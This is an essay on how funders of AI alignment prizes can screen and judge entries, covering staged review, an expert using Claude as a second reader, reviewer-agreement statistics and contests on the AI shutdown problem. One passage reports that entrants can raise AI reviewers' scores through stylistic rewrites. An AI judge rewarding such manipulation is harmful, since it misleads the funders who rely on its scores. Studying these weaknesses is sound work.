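When everyone can train for a published test, its only effect is to exclude a few good entries. In the fourth case, most of the benefit comes from the secret tests, and holding back 40% of the money adds a little. Holding back all of it would be much more effective, but researchers would not be paid until the next generation of models arrived.

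The organisers would need early access to new models, and a developer might refuse it or provide it too late. Anthropic and DeepMind set a precedent by running the Inverse Scaling Prize's entries on models that outsiders couldn't use. If a funder can't get a promise of similar help before the contest opens, it can wait for a new downloadable model, though the best of these are usually some months behind the leading systems.

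## Using scarce expert time when entries are many

Secret tests on several models are practical for a dozen finalists, but someone has to choose those finalists from all the entries. Leike allowed three hours for each review of a conference paper. At that rate, one expert would need 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, to read 200 entries once, and a panel of three, each reading every entry, would need 1,800 hours. The people best qualified to judge alignment research are mostly the people doing it, so each hour they spend judging usually means an hour less research.

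A funder with less time than that can have one expert skim everything, divide the entries among a panel, or have junior readers remove the weaker ones first. Dividing the entries is quick, but the result depends partly on which judge gets which entry. Having junior readers screen first lets the expert spend longer on each remaining entry, but they may have already rejected the best one.

Suppose the expert in the earlier example has 120 hours. Spread over 200 entries, that is 36 minutes each, and the expert passes 80% of the 4 real contributions and 10% of the 196 empty ones, as before. Now suppose junior readers screen the entries first, passing 75% of the real ones and 20% of the empty ones. About 42 entries remain. With almost three hours for each, the expert passes 90% of the remaining real ones and 5% of the remaining empty ones. In the last row of the table, a lottery replaces the junior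 readers.

| Arrangement | Real awards | False awards | Precision | Break-even value of a real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads all 200 | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% | 7.1 awards |
| Junior readers choose 42 for the expert | 2.7 | 2.0 | 58% | 1.7 awards |
| A lottery chooses 42 for the expert | 0.8 | 2.1 | 27% | 3.7 awards |

Even the lottery improves precision, because it gives the expert more time per entry, but it discards about four-fifths of the real contributions unread. Junior readers do much better. Reading everything finds slightly more real contributions than screening, but it also produces more false awards. It is the better choice only if a real contribution is worth more than about 36 awards, or $1.8 million when each award is $50,000. If every false award also wastes research worth two awards, that threshold rises to 107 awards. Some alignment funders would value a real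 advance more than that, so they have reason to be wary of a quick first screen.

They would also struggle to find out what the screen had missed. In this example the junior readers reject 158 entries, one of which is real. If the expert reads 20 of the rejected entries at random, the chance of finding it is only about 13%. A funder could learn more by asking a few trusted researchers for good unpublished work, mixing it with the entries under other names, and counting how much of it reaches the expert.

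### Junior readers and senior judges

AI Alignment Awards used staged judging in 2022–23 for its contests on the shutdown problem and goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The organisers mainly wanted to reach people who had never worked on alignment. They asked for a summary of at most 500 words.

AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions. At 500 words each, the summaries would come to 59,000 words, which one person could read in a day. Four judges handled the first round, and three senior judges, Nate Soares of MIRI, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and John Wentworth, handled the next. They gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, and a few honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The advertised maximum was $100,000.

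Some valuable entries take very little time to check. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof about two rules that a designer might want an AI to follow. Under the first rule, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI should prefer the one with the higher average value. Under the second, the AI should prefer one action to another if it is better whether or not the shutdown happens. Snyder proved that no general method can build an AI that follows both rules without sometimes having circular preferences. Four actions with made-up values are enough to illustrate the problem.

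| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| B | 10% | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 90% | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |

The AI prefers A to B and C to D under the first rule, and B to C and D to A under the second, so its preferences run in a circle from A through B, C and D back to A. A junior reader can check this in a few minutes, and Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing proposed solutions.

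Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for two theorems, a proposed solution and a way of training it. Soares praised the entry but wished it were "significantly more distilled". Entries like this need much more of a senior judge's time, so giving every entry equal time makes little sense.

Short summaries also suit some aims better than others. Wentworth wrote that the proposal in one $11,000 entry "isn't particularly promising", but that its author had an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. That was a good reason to pay, because the organisers wanted to find people who might become good researchers. A funder who wanted to buy progress would have had to judge the proposal itself, and probably to read more than 500 words.

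Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, was one of two researchers who criticised AI Alignment Awards' judging before it began. In a comment on the announcement, Bowman said that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small, insular community would look fishy to established researchers. Bowman expected the judging to be fair and was mostly worried about how it would look. But appearances affect who enters, and therefore whose work the panel can reward.

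The organisers replied that few people had thought seriously about these two problems, and that their judges included the researchers who led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation and a foundational paper on corrigibility. They agreed that measurable criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, all else being equal, but thought nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to measure progress on them. They also said established researchers were not their main audience. This is a reasonable defence of the judges' expertise, but it largely fails to address Bowman's concern about the field's reputation.

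Koen Holtman, who had published several papers on corrigibility, thought it strange to expect meaningful progress from 500-word essays that undergraduates and graduate students would judge first. Holtman also associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs an entire scientific revolution, and wondered what would happen to less radical proposals. The organisers said that students would screen entries only if many arrived, and that they would often give feedback on promising summaries and ask for a longer version. They wanted summaries first so that entrants wouldn't spend months on experiments or formal proofs before anyone had looked at the idea. Holtman said this made the contest look less weird, and volunteered to judge. The organisers asked for more information, but Holtman was not among the seven judges they named with the results.

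The winning entries are some evidence against Holtman's worry about radical views. One $6,000 prize went to Ethan Perez and three colleagues for using language models to write tests of other language models, which is ordinary experimental work. The same prize gives some support to the charge of insularity, because Perez had advised the contest. For that reason, the organisers divided the money among the other three.

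### One expert and an AI second reader

Max Harms had no panel for the first grant round of the Corrigibility Research Fund, whose results came out in September 2026. Over 100 people applied for a total of about $2.5 million, and Harms, who also chose the fund's retroactive prizes, could give out at most $150,000.

Harms read every application and privately labelled about 75% of them not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. After excluding scams and hopeless cases, Harms gave the other 93 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, each in a separate session, along with a draft description of the judging method. Claude had to research the applicant, look for red flags and choose one of the same three labels.

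If Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising at all, Harms read Claude's reasons. If Claude seemed to have missed something important, Harms added a note to the method and ran the application again with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.

| Harms's first label | Claude's first label | Outcome | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | The same | Harms usually moved on | 73% |
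| Very promising | Promising | Harms read Claude's reasons and moved on | 5% |
| Promising | Very promising | Harms read Claude's reasons and moved on | 1% |
| Promising | Not promising | Harms came round to Claude's verdict | 9% |
| Promising | Not promising | Claude changed its verdict on the second run | 1% |
| Promising | Not promising | Harms overrode Claude | 1% |
| Not promising | Promising | Harms came round to Claude's verdict | 4% |
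| Not promising | Promising | Claude changed its verdict on the second run | 3% |
| Not promising | Promising | Harms overrode Claude | 2% |

(The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.) Neither of them called an application very promising when the other had called it not promising.

Harms warned that this agreement was less impressive than it looked, because labeling every entry "Not Promising" would have matched Harms's labels more often. With three labels, that approach would have matched 75% of the time, and Claude matched 73% of the time. But if "promising" and "very promising" count as one label, Claude matched 80% of the time, and labeling every entry "Not Promising" would still have matched 75%.

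Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this. It measures how far two judges agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Based on the rounded shares, Harms and Claude agreed that about 14% of the applications were promising and 66% were not. Harms alone called another 11% promising, and Claude alone another 9%, which brings their totals to 25% and 23%.

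- Actual agreement: 14% + 66% = 80%
- Agreement expected by chance: (25% × 23%) + (75% × 77%) = 63.5%
- Kappa: (80 − 63.5) ÷ (100 − 63.5) = 0.45

The rock's kappa is zero because it gives every application the same label. Claude's kappa of 0.45 indicates moderate agreement, but with only 93 applications, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

Even this probably overstates how much an independent AI judge would agree with Harms, because Claude had read Harms's method and in some cases could see Harms's email replies to the applicant, which revealed some of Harms's opinion. The kappa mainly measures how well Claude could apply Harms's taste, not whether that taste was good. If Harms misunderstands something about corrigibility, an AI that follows the same method will tend to make the same mistake.

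The second reading changed Harms's mind about roughly 12 applications in about 13 hours, though Harms spent much of that time on other work. Harms valued it mostly as a way to pay attention and give people a second chance. About eight of the changes were downwards and four upwards. The upward changes are more interesting, because a tired reader working alone would have rejected those applications. But Harms changed these verdicts after reading Claude's arguments, and a fluent argument can persuade a tired reader whether or not it is right.

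Claude also checked some of the wrong things. When applicants boasted about how many tests their software passed, Claude would sometimes download the software and give them credit if the number was true. Harms was worried instead about applicants pretending to understand corrigibility. In two of the cases where Harms overrode Claude, proven academics had cited Harms's work in ways that Claude considered legitimate but Harms found superficial.

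The fund made eight grants worth $132,000. These were grants for proposals, so only part of the experience carries over to prizes. A prize judge also faces many entries, most of them weak, and can use an AI second reader in the same way. But Harms was partly betting on people. Nick R., a physician, got $1,500 for a small study that Harms described as mostly a speculative bet on the applicant moving into AI safety work. A judge of finished work can check more of what matters and doesn't have to guess as much about the author. An AI reader may therefore do better on a contest for theorems than it did here, though it would have much the same trouble with matters of taste in a contest for new framings.

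Contests can also give entrants feedback, if they leave time for it. Several grantees first sent Harms weak or unfocused proposals, then sent much better ones after some criticism. Harms found one team's first submission marginal and its revision very promising. A contest that judged each entry only once, on the closing date, would have rejected these grantees.

### Track records, flattery and fluent prose

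A judge with a few minutes for each entry relies on signals that are quick to read, and each can mislead. Harms thinks an applicant's identity is often more informative than the application, because someone with a record of good alignment work is much less likely to be a fraud. But relying on identity gives well-known people more money than is ideal and makes the field insular. As a compromise, Harms favors outsiders who were already interested in corrigibility before the fund existed.

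This also has a drawback. Two of the eight grantees had contacted Harms months earlier, after hearing Harms on a podcast, and one had become a primary colleague in discussing Harms's approach. Their long interest was good evidence of sincerity, but it also gave them months to learn what Harms likes, an advantage that an equally able stranger who discovered the topic in August did not have.

Harms knows that publishing so many opinions invites Goodharting, and accepts this for the sake of transparency. To guard against it, Harms became suspicious of applicants who cited *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* but didn't seem the type to have read it, because an AI agent had probably told them to cite it. Harms considers real engagement a great sign, and says that people who have it can say what the work fails to answer. This is Harms's reply to the possible objection that applicants are penalised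 both for ignoring the work and for citing it. Naming a gap in the work is harder than citing it, and a contest could easily ask every entrant for one specific disagreement with the judges' published views. An AI could draft this too, but the judge could ask the entrant about it in conversation.

Fluent AI prose may be the most troublesome signal, because judges could once reject many weak entries for bad writing alone. Harms counts obviously AI-written text against an application. The applicant may have weak English or be too busy with research to write, but may also lack motivation, be unable to see how bad the text is, or have told an AI agent to find funding. Harms admits that the penalty hurts outsiders who may be brilliant, and doesn't see a way to avoid this.

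The penalty will also become less reliable. Harms has publicly described some of the signs, such as long strings of numbers ending in "zero failures" where an insight should be, so applicants in later rounds can ask an AI to remove them. The penalty will then fall only on careless applicants, who may include researchers with good ideas whom a judge would not want to lose.

### How well AI judges predict quality

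AI judges, by contrast, have tended to favor AI prose. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by AI and only 49% of papers written by people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had an AI rewrite each paper after reading an AI review of it. The changes were mostly stylistic and added no new experiments, but they raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. An entrant can do this in minutes without breaking any normal contest rule.

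Several recent studies have compared AI scores with human ones on real submissions. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compared how well each predicted later citations of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Baumann and colleagues made the same comparison for acceptance, using later ICLR papers that had received both human and AI-written reviews. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compared AI models' scores for 142 Swedish medical grant proposals from 1994 with the original experts' scores.

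| Study | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhou | Correlation with citations | 0.38 for the best method | 0.57 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Chance that an accepted paper outscores a rejected one | 71% | 82% |
| Sandström and Thelwall | Correlation with expert scores | 0.22 on average, 0.33 at best | About 0.6 between experts |

People did better in all three, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to AI. The people who made the acceptance decisions could see both human and AI reviews, so human scores may have predicted those decisions partly because the decision-makers trusted human reviews more. Huang and Zhou's models were small or old, and they mostly read only abstracts. Sandström and Thelwall chose medium-sized models that a funder could run on its own computers to keep applications private.

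Stronger models seem to do better. Alignment Journal's review of such experiments reports an early comparison by the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. Overall ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another, while smaller models did much worse. The comparison covered fewer than 50 papers, so it is weak evidence that the two models match human evaluators, but both are now well behind the best available. Results from GPT-4o-mini are therefore a poor reason for a funder to reject current AI judges.

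Harms's rock also appears in Huang and Zhou's results. When they ran GPT-4o-mini on all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025, no method sorted papers more accurately than rejecting them all, which would have been right 59.5% of the time. The model gave nearly every paper a passing mark, so it rejected only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the threshold. After Huang and Zhou moved the pass mark so that the right share failed, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about zero to 0.11. The model's ranking was therefore a little informative, even though its original pass/fail judgments were not. A contest should use an AI judge to rank entries and let the organisers decide how many go forward, instead of asking the AI which ones are good enough.

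AI models are better at separating weak entries from good ones than at picking out the best. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three AI models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none reproduced the human distinction between ordinary accepted papers and those chosen for talks. A prize judge mostly needs to pick out the best entries, so a human expert should still choose the winners.

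AI is also better at finding errors than at judging importance. The 2026 AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review with no score, for less than $1 a paper. According to Alignment Journal, survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine qualities, including the detection of technical errors. The AI reviews were weak on novelty and significance, and only 14% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. For an alignment prize, this suggests using AI mainly to check correctness, where an expert can quickly confirm a reported error.

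An AI that can't judge importance can still save a lot of expert time. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) describes a 2025 conference for AI-written papers, where three AI reviewers read 253 complete submissions and sent the best 79 to human experts. The organisers accepted 48 of these. This saved experts from reviewing the other 174 submissions, but it also means the experiment can't show how many of those were good. The three models' average scores ranged from 2.3 to 4.2 out of 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average, called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, but the human expert suspected that the paper left out negative results.

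The Spanish foundation La Caixa has a more cautious system. An AI picks out the weakest grant proposals, and two human experts then read each of those quickly. A proposal misses a full review only if the AI and both experts rate it as weak. Each proposal therefore has three chances at a full review, and Sandström and Thelwall say the system has reduced the number of reviews only slightly.

The same rule would help in the 200-entry example. Suppose two first-stage readers, one of them an AI, each pass 75% of the real entries and 20% of the empty ones, and an entry goes forward if either passes it. If they make mistakes independently, 94% of the real entries go forward, compared with 75% for a single reader. About 74 entries go forward in total, so the expert has a little over an hour and a half for each.

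A person and an AI are more likely to judge entries independently than two AIs are. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Adding a second AI to the first stage would be cheap, but a student would be more likely to catch overlooked entries.

None of these studies tested whether AI can judge future usefulness. Citations, acceptance decisions and expert scores reflect what researchers thought of the work at the time or soon afterwards. An AI that predicted these measures perfectly would save experts a lot of reading but would also repeat their mistakes about which ideas will help with later systems.

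### Entry limits, videos and paid reviews

Organisers can also reduce the number of weak entries by asking more of the people who submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying several ways to do this for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important problems without their authors understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027.

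Each person can be an author on at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, which makes authors accountable for their work and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. Everyone may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work on camera.

In November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, slightly more than the top of the expected range. There might have been far more without the rules, but a limit of five papers per author restrains only very prolific authors and wouldn't stop a thousand people from each submitting one weak paper.

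The videos won't save reviewers much time either, because watching all of them would take about 700 hours. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets reviewers skip the videos, but it also lets them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The requirement should deter people who can't explain their own paper. It will also take honest authors some time, and it may count against good researchers who speak badly or in an unfamiliar language. An author could read out a script written by AI, since STOC requires only that a human give the talk.

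A live conversation is harder to fake because the judge chooses the questions. Harms was still unsure about a handful of finalists, so held video calls with them. For a prize with 200 entrants, half-hour calls with 12 finalists would take one judge six hours and add no work for the other 188.

For 2027, ICLR lets most authors submit up to 20 papers, but anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field may submit only one. Its problem is much larger, with about 60,000 submissions by STOC's count, up from 20,000 the year before. But organisers of an alignment prize who want to attract outsiders have little reason to copy a rule that favours insiders. A limit of one entry per person would be fairer and would make everyone choose their best idea.

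Another option is to punish carelessness. Maruccia (2026) reports that arXiv, the main public archive for papers awaiting review, now bans authors for a year if they submit AI-generated text that they clearly haven't checked. The evidence can be as plain as a chatbot's offer to make further changes, left in the text. Such a rule catches blatant cases with almost no expert time, but it misses the polished, empty entries that cause most false awards.

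| Measure | Main benefit | Main cost | How a weak entrant can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on entries | Stops one person flooding the contest | Excludes a prolific person's extra good ideas | Recruit other people to submit |
| Public names | Makes authors answerable for errors | Favours known researchers | Find a respected co-author |
| Video from every entrant | Deters people who can't explain their work | Takes time from every honest entrant | Rehearse a script written by AI |
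| Live call with finalists | Tests understanding with unexpected questions | Takes judges' time and may penalise nervous speakers | Study the entry thoroughly before the call |

The last way to evade the call is almost harmless, because someone who studies an entry until they can defend it has gained the understanding the call was meant to test. But the entry may still be wrong or useless.

These measures put the burden on entrants, but a funder can also pay for more expert time. Alignment Journal planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale it gave was $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the reviewer finished early and $300 for writing the public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The journal's founders thought an average of about $3,000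 per paper was very reasonable, since a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

The journal's founders had already tried a simpler pay scale, about $850 a paper, for the proceedings of an alignment conference called ODYSSEY. Initial reviews came in promptly, possibly because of the conference deadline, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. When the founders described the trial, they hadn't paid or surveyed the reviewers, so it gives little evidence about whether money improves reviews. Some of the best-qualified people, including most UK AISI staff, can't accept payment. The journal proposed giving their fees to charity, but admitted that this was a much weaker incentive.

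Alignment Journal also planned to publish reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper, and to let them sign the summary. This gives reviewers a reason to be careful, since their names would appear beside a bad paper. Reviewers of rejected papers would stay anonymous, which protects junior researchers from reprisals. The plan therefore discourages accepting bad papers more than rejecting good ones, and a nervous reviewer might reject a paper to be safe. A prize could correct for this by letting a judge publicly back one entry that the rest of the panel rejected, and crediting the judge if the entry later proves valuable.

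Reviewing all 200 entries at $3,000 each would cost $600,000, more than twice what the ELK contest paid out in prizes. Reviewing only the 42 that survive screening would cost about $127,000. If careful reviews do as well as the expert does with almost three hours per entry, screening and review together would prevent about 17.6 false awards, saving the funder around $880,000 at $50,000 per award.

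## Handling disagreement among judges

A funder who pays for careful reviews will usually want more than one per entry, and the judges will often disagree. Some of the disagreement is noise. A judge who gives an entry seven out of ten today might have given it five on another day, when less tired or after reading different entries. Some of it comes from different beliefs about how AI risk will unfold. Two judges can read Goodfire's probe paper equally carefully and still value it differently, because one expects the first dangerous AI to be a larger version of today's models and the other expects something new.

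Adding judges reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't settle a difference in beliefs. Suppose half the experts in a field think an entry deserves 90 points out of 100 and half think it deserves 10. Each expert's score also varies at random by about 20 points from week to week. A panel of 16, with eight from each camp, will give an average close to 50, which nobody on the panel thinks is the right score, with a random error of only about 5 points (20 ÷ √16). If the organiser had invited twelve experts from the enthusiastic camp and four from the other, the average would have been close to 70, with the same random error.

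### Conference papers and grant proposals

The 77% agreement that Leike cited comes from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, where the organisers sent a random 10% of submissions to two committees. Neither committee knew the other existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with those of a similar experiment in 2014.

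| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

These figures give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.31 for 2014 and 0.35 for 2021. Both are higher than the average kappa of 0.17 in an analysis of 48 studies of journal review, cited in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014).

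The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the 882 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced about one. An alignment contest meant to find 4 real contributions among 200 entries has to be about as selective as those committees were.

Afterwards, the organisers showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers the two committees had disagreed on. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the reviewer think the other committee was right. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, similarly attribute about half of the variation in recommendations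 to subjective opinion.

Some of the disagreements arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close earlier result that the other had missed. Judges can usually resolve these disagreements by telling each other what they found.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree at all about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was internally consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses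 into a score.

However, these applications were all fairly good. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had funded some straight away and the rest after revision. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) explains that when proposals are similar in quality, measured agreement is likely to fall to zero even if reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range. The experiment is therefore a good warning for a panel choosing among finalists, but it doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise poor work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weak applications 81–82% of the time, but top-scoring ones only 33–35% of the time. More expert pairs did no better.

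*Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) gives a reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer across the full range of NIH applications. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. Averaging the scores of several reviewers raises it to about 0.61 with three reviewers, 0.76 with six and 0.84 with ten. NIH used about 2.8 reviewers per application and funded 18% of applications. Bartoš and Martinková calculate that, at that level of reliability, about 40% of the funded applications would not have been among the best 18%.

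That 40% is a minimum. The calculation assumes that reviewers' scores, apart from random error, measure exactly what the funder wants. If every reviewer overrates fashionable topics, that shared mistake raises reliability and lowers the estimated error rate. Scores can also be fairly reliable without predicting much. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis of NIH grants in which scores barely predicted later results between the top 2% and the top 20%, the range where funders usually set the funding cutoff.

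*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. It divides noise into three types. Level noise is a reviewer's general harshness or leniency, pattern noise is a reviewer's reaction to certain kinds of proposal, and occasion noise is the change in one person's judgement from day to day. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement. Another 24.1% came from the applications, some of which divided reviewers more than others, and 55.2% was unexplained, which would include both pattern and occasion noise.

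Correcting for harsh judges, for instance by ranking each judge's scores, would probably remove only a little of the disagreement. Hand-picked subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They calculate that, at the reliability found in several earlier studies, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard for good reliability. Few alignment contests could find that many. Agreement is sometimes high, as *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports for a European Union research programme.

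The NeurIPS reviewers are the closest of these groups to an alignment panel, because they judge finished work in machine learning. But they decide whether to accept a paper for a conference, which is easier than judging whether it will help with systems that nobody has built. An alignment panel would probably agree less than they do, except about proofs and counterexamples.

### Estimates of value in AI safety

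For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six people to value 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The participants came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They used an app to compare the works in pairs, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other.

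The judges ranked the works in broadly similar orders but disagreed enormously about the size of the differences in value. Fin Moorhouse judged the work he ranked highest to be roughly 100,000 times as valuable as the one he ranked lowest, while Gavin Leech judged his highest-ranked work to be more than a trillion times as valuable as his lowest.

The participants also contradicted themselves within an hour or two. One series of comparisons by Misha Yagudin implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but Yagudin put the figure at 33 when comparing the two directly. That difference is clearly noise, since Yagudin's beliefs had presumably not changed in between. Some of the disagreement between people may have arisen because several were unsure whether "value" meant everything that followed from a work or only what would not have happened without it. A prize panel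 can avoid that confusion by defining the term before anyone scores.

Sempere (2022) ran a later experiment that was closer to alignment funding, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Six researchers valued nine grants about four years after Open Philanthropy made them. Most of the researchers used two methods, the same kind of paired comparison and a comparison of each grant with a reference grant and ultimately with a year of Christiano's work. The ranges that one person gave for the same grant by the two methods often did not overlap.

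The researchers then discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates, which mostly agreed, but only loosely. For one grant, the six ranges overlapped only between 48 and 54, and one researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers may have learned the same facts from one another or merely given in to social pressure.

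NIH research gives some reason to suspect the latter. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale similar to kappa's. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. A funder who saw only one of those panels could easily have mistaken its agreement for accuracy.

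Surveys show which areas of AI safety divide experts most. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate up to 105 research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, defined as how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. The variance of the ratings (the average squared distance from their mean) measures disagreement. Random ratings would produce a variance of about 2, and an even split between 1s and 5s would produce about 4.

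| Research area | Most ratings received | Variance, averaged over importance and tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 16 | 0.29 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 9 | 0.47 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 8 | 1.92 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 7 | 2.56 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 2.80 |

Ratings in the last two areas are more spread out than random ratings would be expected to be, which hints at opposing camps rather than noise, but there are too few ratings to be sure. Strong agreement in other areas is weak evidence of accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published in the areas concerned and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. Nine people who work on monitoring AI agents may agree that it is important because it is their own field.

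Other recent studies suggest that experts can disagree on principle as well as by accident. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated responses for safety, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. When one expert scored an item high, the others systematically scored it low, because they had different views about what an AI should do for a person in distress. Averaging their scores would have hidden this conflict. The study is about chatbots in use today, so an alignment panel might disagree differently, but alignment researchers also have opposing schools of thought about what is safe.

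Judges may also agree more about whether something is correct than about whether it matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms in reviews of papers. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% on how significant it was. Much of that gap may come from chance agreement, since most criticisms were correct and the significance question had three answers instead of two. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.3 for both.

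The closest evidence on how much judges agree about new framings comes from ratings of novelty. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyses experts' ratings of 98 research proposals, most of which had two or three ratings. When each proposal's ratings were split at random into two groups, the groups' novelty scores had a correlation of only 0.26.

### What a second judge adds

In the contest with 200 entries, one judge passed 80% of the 4 real contributions and 10% of the 196 empty ones, for a precision of 14%. Now suppose that each entry also needs approval from a second judge, who has the same pass rates and makes mistakes independently of the first.

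- Real awards: 80% × 80% × 4 = 2.56
- False awards: 10% × 10% × 196 = 1.96
- Precision: 2.56 ÷ (2.56 + 1.96) = 57%

Adding a second judge raises precision fourfold, but 0.64 fewer real contributions receive awards. The second judge is worth having unless a real contribution is worth more than about 29 awards. Above that value, the funder loses more in missed contributions than it saves in awards by rejecting 18.3 entries.

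Precision depends heavily on the judges making independent mistakes. Suppose both judges expect powerful AI to look much like today's language models, so the second approves half of the first one's false awards. Nearly 10 false awards then remain, and precision is only 21%.

| Rule | Real awards | False awards | Precision | Break-even value of a real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% | 7.1 awards |
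| Both judges must approve, independent mistakes | 2.6 | 2.0 | 57% | 1.8 awards |
| Both must approve, shared assumptions | 2.6 | 9.8 | 21% | 4.8 awards |
| Two of three must approve, independent mistakes | 3.6 | 5.5 | 40% | 2.5 awards |
| Either judge can approve, independent mistakes | 3.8 | 37.2 | 9% | 10.7 awards |

The judges with shared assumptions would agree more often than the independent ones, so a funder who measured a panel's quality by agreement would prefer the worse pair.

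Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, which is a particular danger in alignment. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes research that people know is good because it works from research that good researchers think is good. Only the second kind of evidence is available for work on superintelligence, and people identify good researchers in much the same way, by the opinions of other good researchers. Ruby calls this "eigen-evaluation", after a mathematical method for ranking things by the rankings of the things that endorse them.

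### Averages, consensus and champions

Averaging handles noise well if judges have similar beliefs and score on a short scale. It works less well for estimates like those in Sempere's experiments. If three judges value an entry at 1, 10 and 1,000, the ordinary average is 337, which mostly reflects one judge's opinion. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers' product, is about 22. Sempere used geometric means, but they failed in the experiment with grants because some researchers gave negative values to grants they thought might have done harm.

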